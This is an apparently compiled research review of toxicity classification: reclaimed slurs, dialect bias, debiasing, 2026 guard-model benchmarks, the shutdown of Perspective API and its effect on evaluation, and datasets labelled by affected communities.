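*Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) argues that such errors come from treating offensiveness as a property of words. In its relational account, offensiveness depends on who is speaking, to whom, about whom, who else can see it, and how much power these people have relative to each other. Mock impoliteness can also do good. Queer people who trade insults with friends build solidarity and get used to the words that hostile strangers will use.

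Díaz and colleagues argue that a platform should not allow an insult just because both sides accept it, since two homophobes could happily exchange slurs about gay people. Consent can also be missing within the community, as when someone new to drag takes the teasing for malice. Díaz and colleagues therefore look at the effects of the language, and suggest that a platform can allow offensive words if it can verify that they do no harm.

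That principle is sensible but very hard to apply as a test. A tweet that delights its recipient may upset a stranger who doesn't know the two people, and a platform can't practically check every reader's reaction. The account is more useful for explaining why nobody can reliably judge "Us queers said this would happen, you clowns" from its text alone.

Supplying the missing context also creates risks. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a detector of reclaimed slurs that uses inferred information about the user. A language model first estimates, from a tweet and the user's profile text, how likely the user is to be LGBTQ+. A second model learns to make the same estimate, and the detector combines it with a model trained on hate speech. A platform that adopted this method would guess its users' sexuality, which could endanger them if the guesses leaked or a hostile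 government demanded them. Users who keep their sexuality out of their profiles might also be mistaken for outsiders.

Telling human annotators who is speaking carries a different risk. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) write in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field, that this information can help annotators recognise harmless uses of a slur but can also bring out their prejudices against the speaker's group.

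### Abuse that classifiers miss

A classifier that depends on words typical of abuse will also miss abuse that doesn't contain them. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on 3,000 handwritten sentences, 300 of them toxic, in which swearwords didn't help identify the toxic ones, and none of the classifiers did well. One of the toxic sentences said that smelly French people make cheese.

These misses can harm the same groups as the false alarms. In the experiments by Sap and colleagues, the classifier trained on the Founta tweets classified as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels. Spam may account for much of that difference. Even so, a platform that used this classifier would tend to be stricter with AAE speakers than with people who attack them in standard English.

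Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but lets more abuse through. Deleting the words that trigger false alarms can also let abuse through. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that when a simple word list caught implicit hate, it did so largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms.

### Debiasing after the fact

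Since relabelling a dataset is expensive, researchers have tried to correct the classifier instead. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, which works with three components. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict toxicity, and an "adversary" uses them to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. The adversary learns to find traces of the dialect, and the encoder then learns to hide them by minimising

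loss = 0.05 × (error in predicting toxicity) + 0.95 × (error of the adversary's output relative to 0.5)

An adversary that always outputs 0.5 is only guessing the dialect, so the encoder does best when its output lets the classifier predict toxicity but doesn't help the adversary predict dialect.

On the Founta tweets, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one point. On the HateBase tweets, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the very small number of harmless AAE tweets in the test data. The method is also limited because, when nearly every AAE tweet is labeled "offensive", signs of the dialect also predict the label well, so hiding the dialect during training makes the label harder to predict. In their experiments, removing more of the dialect information eventually made accuracy drop steeply.

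Zhou and colleagues compared changing the labels with other debiasing methods. One method trains the classifier alongside a second model that sees only the estimated dialect, to reduce the classifier's reliance on dialect. Another keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for a classifier to label, on the theory that it can label the easy ones using shortcuts.

To relabel tweets cheaply, the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier labeled its rewrite harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. For example, a complaint about a friend who is a "bad texter" lost its toxic label because the rewrite no longer contained "yo ass".

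| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | All tweets by African American authors flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing the labels worked best and was the only one of these methods that clearly narrowed the gap between African American and white authors. Training on the hardest tweets lowered both groups' rates by about the same amount. Changing the labels probably worked better because debiasing is meant to weaken the link between dialect and toxicity but leaves the mistaken labels in place, so training still rewards the classifier for calling a harmless tweet in African American English toxic.

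Zhou and colleagues stress that the relabelling was only a demonstration. They agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50, so roughly one in six may have been wrong. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and a rewrite can remove a real insult along with the dialect. The test labels also came from the original annotators, so the table can't show whether the new classifier misses more real abuse among AAE speakers. The researchers recommend that AAE speakers or experts do the labelling instead.

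Debiasing for particular words had side effects. When Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier to rely less on swearwords, false alarms on harmless swearing fell from 64.7% to 43.7%. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false alarms on neutral words for minorities rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Garg and colleagues likewise conclude that debiasing methods have been less effective for toxicity detection than researchers had hoped, given how well the methods worked in other language tasks.

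### Guard models in 2026

Those experiments used classifiers that are now several generations old. Sabadin and colleagues tested newer guard models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to expose particular weaknesses. They compared the models' scores on two kinds of sentence: hate without slurs or swearing, and harmless text that resembles hate, such as neutral mentions of minorities, replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs. The last column of the table gives the chance that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.50.

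| System (English results) | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Hate scored above harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

Guard models are clearly better than the older classifier at telling implicit hate from harmless text. They have improved most at catching hate, and false alarms remain common. PolyGuard misses almost no hate but flags most of the harmless sentences. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the replies that condemn hate. The result on reclaimed slurs is some progress, since the four systems in the original HateCheck study got between 60% and 82% of them wrong. Qwen3Guard also labels some texts "controversial", and if a platform blocked those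 too, the small version would flag at least 78% of the harmless sentences in most languages.

The gains were also uneven across languages. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, while the small version missed 50% and 72%. PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless sentences in Arabic, its highest rate in any language, and still missed 16% of the hate.

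These tests are somewhat unfair to the guard models, whose developers built them to screen chatbot requests rather than social media posts. On the other hand, HateCheck has been public since 2021, and the models may have seen it in training. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops harm-detection software of the kind the paper recommends, but they published their code and tested none of the company's products.

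Systems did worse on real posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the group the slur targets had judged whether each use was reclaimed. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority answer ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. For the N-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

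The human answers are an unreliable standard, however. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), where annotators from the same community agreed only slightly better than chance on which uses were reclaimed. The researchers also told annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas guard models such as WildGuard received only the text. The models' low agreement with the majority of annotators is therefore partly a result of the task, but the task doesn't explain why WildGuard made no distinction at all between the posts.

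Unlike older classifiers, some of these systems take their policy as written instructions, so a developer can change what they flag without retraining them. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more lenient overall and only slightly better at distinguishing the two. Explicit definitions improved GPT-4o's performance but worsened Llama 3's.

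Classifiers also still flag neutral mentions of minorities outside artificial tests. In an audit by Stranisci and colleagues, both Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard flagged web sentences about transgender people far more often than sentences about cisgender people, although some of that difference may be due to the content of the sentences.

The evidence on dialect is less direct, because neither Chance and Chang nor Sabadin and colleagues compared AAE with other English while keeping the meaning the same. Their results therefore don't show whether the gap that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 has closed. The poor results on the N-word are a reason to doubt that it has, because a system that can't recognise casual use of the word will keep flagging people who use it with friends. A direct test would need pairs of messages with the same meaning in both dialects, written and checked by AAE speakers.

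## When one toxicity score becomes the standard measure

For most of the past decade, researchers could measure a text's toxicity without training a classifier. They could send the text to Perspective API, Jigsaw's free scoring service, and get back a number between 0 and 1. This score originally predicted how crowd workers would judge a website comment. Researchers then used it to choose training data for language models and to grade the models' output. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

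### From crowd labels to a score

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the idea to a meeting between Perspective's developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and they built this into their definition of toxicity.

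At least ten crowd workers rated each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged their answers into one label. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) lists Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites as sources of the comments. However, the dataset was proprietary, and Rieder and Skop found that its exact composition was never clear.

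Comment systems mostly used the score to decide which comments a person should review. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for one such system, lists a default limit of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the new version also scores too high, a moderator decides. In a study that scores millions of posts, no moderator is there to catch the mistakes.

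### How "and" became "or"

Jigsaw's public definition, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Under the instructions to crowd workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, a comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, read this as a change from "both" to "either", so that rudeness alone was enough.

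The change matters for a comment like "Us queers said this would happen, you clowns". If Carla reads it as teasing between friends, she could find "clowns" rude but expect nobody to leave over it. She should then answer "toxic" under the instructions and "not toxic" under the public definition. The word "otherwise" is also ambiguous, and some workers may have understood rudeness as just one way of driving people out. Researchers using the score did not all state the same definition. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, includes "or otherwise" in its paraphrase.

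The assumption that toxic comments make people leave is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. Toxic posts may still make some people leave, since the same post can drive out the person it attacks and hold the attention of others. The effect depends on the reader, so a score for the text alone can't capture it.

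### Why 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people object

Jigsaw's documentation described the score as how likely a reader would be to perceive a comment as toxic, so 0.7 sounds like seven readers in ten. Hartmann and colleagues report, however, that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On most websites the share is much smaller. If a site's comments otherwise resemble that dataset, then

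odds that a comment is toxic = score / (1 − score) × share toxic / (1 − share toxic)

For a score of 0.7, the first fraction is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are 2.33 × 0.11, or 0.26, which is a probability of about 21%. On a site where 1% are toxic, the probability is about 2%.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a similar gap in practice. They chose 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, spread evenly over the range of scores, and five trained annotators applied Jigsaw's definition to them. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being called toxic by most annotators. One annotator called 12 of the tweets toxic and another called 103, so a different panel could have produced quite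 different results.

Even a corrected probability would predict a merged label rather than the share of people who object. It also would not measure severity, because a higher score means more confidence that the label applies.

Researchers often use a threshold to convert the score to a yes or no, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two that scored above 0.8. Vidgen and colleagues recommend that researchers label a sample of their own data and use it to correct the scores. On tweets they had set aside for testing, this reduced the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.06.

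### 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues searched for research that used or studied Perspective and sorted the papers by hand.

| Use | Papers | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83 | a result for other classifiers to beat |
| Evaluating language models | 61 | a grade for the models' outputs |
| Studying online discourse | 50 | a measure of how toxic posts are |
| Filtering training text | 29 | a rule for removing documents |
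| Critique | 18 | the subject of the paper |

Of these papers, 140 (the second, third and fourth rows) used the score as a measuring instrument, so its errors became part of their findings. The 83 baseline comparisons do little to validate the score. If a benchmark's labels record hate speech, a good result shows only that what Perspective scores as toxic overlaps with hate speech. If the labels record toxicity, they usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result shows that the model learned the scheme but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

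Perspective spread in large part because it was convenient. It was free, returned a score in a tenth of a second and worked on text that hadn't been prepared. Once benchmarks relied on it, researchers also needed it to compare new results with old ones. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used the service to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data.

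### Scores that changed and scores that missed

RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark by Gehman and colleagues, became the standard test of whether a language model writes toxic text. It contains 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. The benchmark splits each sentence in half, a model continues the first half 25 times, and Perspective scores each continuation. One of the two main measures is how often at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-3, this happened with 50% of the harmless prompts.

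Counting the worst of 25 attempts makes the test very sensitive to false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of harmless continuations, independently of each other, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still fail on 53% of prompts (1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53). That error rate is plausible, since Gehman and colleagues' own judgments of 100 GPT-2 outputs matched Perspective's on 80%, though they don't say how many of the disagreements were false alarms.

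Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the score, often without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same prompts to Perspective again (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 were newly rated toxic. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, though their counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

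Retraining a toxicity classifier makes comparisons unfair when researchers copy the scores of earlier methods from published papers and send only their own outputs to the current model. UDDIA, a method of making language models less toxic, had an average worst-case score of 33.2% on publication and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later. A new method that worked equally well would have appeared much better when compared with UDDIA's published score. The new scores may well have been more accurate, and a classifier has to change as slurs do.

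HELM, the collection of benchmarks from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, had the same problem because its maintainers added models over time. Rescoring changed the results of 13 of its 37 models and the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar scores that a small change reordered them, though the least toxic ones hardly moved.

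Some errors came from using the score to measure things Jigsaw had not designed it for. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of congressional tweets in which Perspective's F1 against human labels of political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier would get about that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and was right about a third of those it flagged. Toxicity and incivility are different constructs, so researchers who treated them as the same are as much at fault for this result as Perspective is.

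Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. This is only one word. Jigsaw may also not have supported Hindi yet, since Rieder and Skop's list of languages from that year doesn't include it, but anyone who submitted the word still got what looked like a valid score.

### The same tool as filter and examiner

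A developer can use Perspective to remove toxic documents from a model's training text, then use it again to grade the model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained models only on those with toxicity scores below a limit. Limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They filtered with Perspective rather than a classifier of their own because it best matched their evaluation.

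These limits are far stricter than a comment system's limit of 0.8. In a test for AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, a sentence in which a Black woman agreed with the previous comment scored 0.32. A comment system would have published it, but all three filters would have rejected a document with that score.

The strictest filter reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 17%. When Welbl and colleagues also screened the model's outputs, the share fell to 1%. They screened with a different classifier so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and score them. But they trained that classifier on the Civil Comments data, which Jigsaw had also labelled, so the two classifiers could share some errors.

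Human raters then judged the outputs and agreed that toxicity had fallen, so the methods did work. But after the strongest detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

When toxic outputs become rare enough, most of a classifier's flags are false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 900 of them and 180 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are correct. If only 50 are toxic, it flags 45 of them and 199 harmless ones, so only 18% of its flags are correct. A developer who tries to lower the toxicity score further is then mostly training the model to avoid whatever causes false alarms.

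Filtering also worsened the models' predictions more for text about actresses than about male actors, more for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than in white-aligned English. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned ones, even after filtering. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each dialect, found no clear difference.

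Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage with other methods. They used the Civil Comments labels to detoxify an already trained GPT-2, either by training it further on harmless comments or by steering or screening its output. Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence of what filtering removes from training text, but it is only indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With one steering method, it rose by a factor of 2.1 for harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 for harmless tweets that named a minority. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when continuing tweets in African American English (AAE).

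The true damage may be greater, because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which test tweets were harmless. That part of the test therefore excluded any harmless tweet that Perspective wrongly flagged.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circle hides errors, since a model that has learned Perspective's mistakes will do well on a test that contains them. Developers who look only at the score will miss these errors, but Welbl and colleagues exposed the problem with only 300 human-rated samples per model. Jigsaw's Vasserman warned in the interview that removing too much text could leave a model unable to talk about some identities. Nobody has yet measured how much of the bias in current models comes from such filtering.

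### The case for Perspective

Perspective was often better than the alternatives. In the election study by Vidgen and colleagues, it had a 90% chance of scoring a random toxic tweet above a random harmless one. The figure for the classifier by Davidson and colleagues was 75%, although that was for hate speech and on a different sample of tweets. These figures measure only how well a classifier ranks texts, so it can do well on them even if its scores are misleading as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of hate speech on a typical day on Twitter, in which Perspective did very poorly but still beat academic models.

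Jigsaw was unusually open for a commercial provider. It published datasets, research papers and a description of the English model's performance. When it found that its model over-flagged words like "gay", it disclosed the problem and ran a public competition to fix it. It also advised against moderation without human review. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason critics have found so much to fault, and that closed competitors may be worse.

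### The closure and the archive

In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google ended the project. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or run RealToxicityPrompts on a new model in the original way. Hartmann and colleagues therefore collected scores for 5.9 million texts in 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They released the scores, the date of each query and identifiers for matching scores to texts, but not the texts themselves. About a third of the records are from Civil Comments.

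Developers can use the archive to see where a new classifier differs from Perspective. They can't use it to score new texts. They also can't use it to recover the versions of Perspective that earlier papers used, because all its scores date from 2026. The API doesn't report which version of the model produced a score, so researchers know only the date of each query. Agreement with the archived scores would not prove that a new classifier is accurate, since a perfect imitation would repeat Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

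### What could replace it

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor. The five technical ones are fixed versions that researchers can cite, a clearly stated construct, information about the speaker and the conversation, scores that reflect how much people agree, and separate tests for each language. The five governance requirements are independence from the systems under test, open data and model weights, a definition developed with affected communities, regular outside audits, and funding from more than one source.

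| Replacement | Attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | researchers can keep their own copy | learned Jigsaw's construct from Jigsaw's data; covers seven languages, not 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | free and easy to use | 13 fixed categories; the model can change under the same name |
| Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | users can write their own policy | the construct changes with the policy, and users may not record its wording |
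| General language models as judges | can follow detailed instructions and read a conversation | results depend on the prompt, the settings and the model version |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clearly stated construct. A researcher could come close by keeping a copy of an open-weight guard model and publishing the exact policy with each result. That would make a study repeatable, but it wouldn't show that the model follows the policy. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs, for example, it also became more lenient towards derogatory ones.

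Using language models as judges could recreate both of Perspective's main problems. Versions change quickly. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for forum software, one user complains that Gemini Flash 2.0 is not good enough for moderation and learns that it is already several versions out of date. The same model can also both label a classifier's training data and judge its results. *ToxiREX* used GPT-4o to select its comments and label most of its training data, so using GPT-4o as the judge would reward classifiers for copying it. The dataset's human-labelled comments allow a more independent check, though GPT-4o helped select those too.

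Some of the requirements are expensive or conflict with other goals. Scores that reflect annotator agreement need many annotators per text, and information about speakers puts their privacy at risk. Maintainers must update a classifier for new slurs while keeping old results repeatable, which they can do by keeping earlier versions available. Shared ownership has a precedent in Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, which Meta transferred to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, and they call on three academic associations to set up a permanent body with its own funding. They concede that their ten requirements reflect researchers' priorities and that the communities most affected by toxicity scores have yet to review them.

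## Datasets made with the communities concerned

Jigsaw's developers met women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign before defining toxicity, but crowd workers with no particular connection to those women labelled the data. Other projects have given affected communities a larger role. Community members have labelled existing texts, supplied examples, discussed what the rules should be and, in a few cases, decided what happens to the finished data. In principle, researchers make fewer decisions at each of these four levels of involvement.

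### Labelling existing texts

*ModelCitizens* compared in-group annotators, who identify with the group that a text is about, with out-group annotators, who don't. It took 2,520 statements about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people from *ToxiGen*, a collection written mostly by GPT-3. GPT-4o then wrote two imitation Reddit conversations around each statement, one hostile and one not. Removing the least realistic conversations left 4,302 statements in context, which together with the 2,520 original statements made 6,822 items.

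They recruited 828 Americans through the platform Prolific and paid them at least $16 an hour. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each item from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of items. Out-group annotators usually saw more harm than in-group annotators did. The exceptions were posts about Asian people, where the out-group more often missed harm that the in-group saw, and posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, where the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

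The wording of the question may explain some of this. All annotators rated how toxic, offensive or harmful a comment was to the group it mentioned. In-group annotators could answer from experience, but the others had to guess how someone else would react, and may have chosen a high rating when in doubt.

The researchers then treated the in-group labels as correct and tested several systems on 669 items.

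| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% |
| o4-mini, the best existing model | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.3% |
| Llama trained on out-group labels | 72.3% |
| Llama trained on both groups' merged labels | 74.9% |
| Llama trained on in-group labels | 75.2% |

The three dedicated moderation tools average 63.6%. This is a poor result, because about 60% of the dataset is harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would score about 60%. Perspective's errors were mostly harmful statements it missed. If the test set has the same share of toxic items as the whole dataset, Perspective caught only about 13% of them at the researchers' threshold of 0.7. *ToxiGen*'s statements contain almost no slurs or swearing, the signals Perspective relied on most.

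The best trained model beat o4-mini by 5.5 points, but the choice of annotators accounts for little of its success. Training on out-group labels raised Llama's accuracy by 8.0 points, and using in-group labels instead added only 2.9 more. Training on merged labels gave accuracy just 0.3 points lower than training on in-group labels, a difference of two items out of 669. In-group training also had an advantage because in-group annotators supplied the test labels.

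### How much of the disagreement is chance

Two panels of three often disagree even when their members come from the same group, so the 27.5% figure does not measure how far the groups differ. The agreement scores allow a rough estimate of how much of it is due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, and averaged 0.36.

If 60% of the items are mild, with 16% of people flagging them, and the other 40% are harsher, with 76% flagging them, alpha is 0.36 and the overall share of toxic answers is right. By the earlier formula, two panels of three from the same population would then disagree on 13% of the mild items and 25% of the harsher ones, or about 18% overall. If opinion varied more smoothly between items (following a beta distribution with the same average and alpha), the overall disagreement would be about 23%.

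Most of the 27.5% could therefore appear even if the groups had identical opinions. These estimates may be somewhat high, because if the published alphas cover all six annotators, any real differences between groups have already lowered those alphas. There is also good evidence of some real difference, since chance alone would produce missed harm and exaggerated harm about equally often. To measure it properly, the researchers would need a second in-group panel for the same items. The estimate implies that such a panel would match the first on only about 80% of items, which also makes the trained model look better.

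A more basic limitation is that the text is machine-written, so the dataset contains little or nothing that members of these communities said to each other. It also contains so few slurs that researchers can hardly use it to test whether in-group annotators are better at recognising reclaimed ones, which is one of the main reasons for recruiting them.

### Supplying the examples

Communities can also describe the harm before anyone builds a test for it. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They recruited through university mailing lists, LGBTQ+ groups' chat channels and social media. About a quarter of respondents were nonbinary and a fifth were transgender. Participation meant recalling painful experiences, so the survey carried a warning and let people skip questions.

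The researchers read all the free-text answers and condensed them into 182 phrases. They inserted these into 11 sentence templates with various names, pronouns and identities, and paired each sentence with one about a straight or cisgender person. One of the 45,540 pairs is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For a language model that writes one word at a time, the score of a sentence S is

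score(S) = sum over the words that both sentences share of log P(word | all the words before it)

The shared words in this pair are "people are sinful". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about queer people scores higher, so a score of 50 means no preference.

Felkner and colleagues found considerable bias in most of the models they tested, such as BERT and GPT-2. Further training on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics reduced the bias more than further training on news articles. They attribute the difference to community members writing the tweets, but they selected the tweets by hashtags and the numbers of anti-trans bills, which anyone can include in a tweet. A high score also doesn't prove that a model endorses a stereotype. A model trained on many articles condemning the claim that queer people are sinful might assign that claim a higher probability than the same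 claim about heterosexuals, which would be an odd thing to write.

The survey's main contribution is its list of stereotypes, which differ between groups such as gay and transgender people. Crowd workers from the general public might not have known all of them. But the researchers decided which survey answers became test sentences.

Activists had more influence on Uli, a browser tool that lets people hide abusive posts on their own screens. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (*The Uli Dataset*, 2023) began with interviews and group discussions with more than thirty activists and researchers in South Asia, who supplied slurs to search for and helped define gendered abuse. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reports that fatigue was the most prominent effect of hate speech raised in these discussions.

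The researchers selected about 8,000 tweets in each of three languages: Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Four of them spent three months simplifying the labels, because the annotators would be activists with other work to do. Pairs of annotators then labelled a hundred posts each and discussed their differences. They discovered that they had been imagining different contexts. The team therefore replaced the question "Is the post gendered abuse?" with two, one assuming that the target was a person of marginalised gender and one assuming that the target was not. At least one annotator answered the two questions differently on 26% of the posts. (The two papers number these questions in opposite orders, so anyone using the data should check which label is which.)

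Twenty annotators started and sixteen finished. The project paid them per post, and all but one, who asked for anonymity, are co-authors of the paper. Agreement on the gendered-abuse questions was between 0.26 and 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha). About 80% of the posts were labelled by only one activist each, because the team could not afford to have three people label everything.

Participants did not mind if the tool hid too much, since they would use it to protect themselves. This is reasonable for a filter that affects only its user's screen. If a platform used the same labels to remove posts for everyone, it would impose the false alarms on people who had not agreed to accept them.

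*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages but defines community more loosely. Trained native speakers of 15 African languages labelled tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and a native speaker was in charge of quality for each language. For some languages, social media influencers asked their followers to submit hateful words anonymously. Searching for tweets required local knowledge. The Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so searching for it returned many harmless tweets.

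Reported agreement was between 0.46 and 0.81, but these figures are not comparable with Uli's because they come from a version of kappa that assumes annotators who guess would choose each of the three labels equally often. In Twi, a language of Ghana, 84% of the tweets are abusive, so annotators would often agree by chance. Correcting for this would lower the reported Twi score from 0.75 to roughly 0.40.

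As with *AfriGuard*, the native speakers don't necessarily belong to the groups under attack. In eight of the 15 languages, the dataset has no hate aimed at disabled people, which may reflect the search words more than what people post. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models trained on the data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results.

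### Discussing the rules

Labels and examples don't show why people object to something. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used discussions to find out. It recruited 44 Americans in four groups (women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians) and paid them $75 an hour, or $150 each. Participants first rated six to nine chatbot conversations alone, then discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again.

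Participants' reasons were often more informative than a rating. In one conversation, the low number of African Americans in technology was blamed on unequal access to computers. A participant called this partly correct but objected that it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules for chatbots and compared them with early rules for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2. The table shows how the rules in each set were spread over four of ten categories.

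| Category | *STELA* | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Being impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Being helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Respecting rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose accounts are often dismissed may care especially about impartiality. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group from the general public, who may care just as much. The figure for harm is low partly because the researchers left out the most toxic conversations to protect participants and prompt discussion. Those conversations would presumably have produced more rules against harm.

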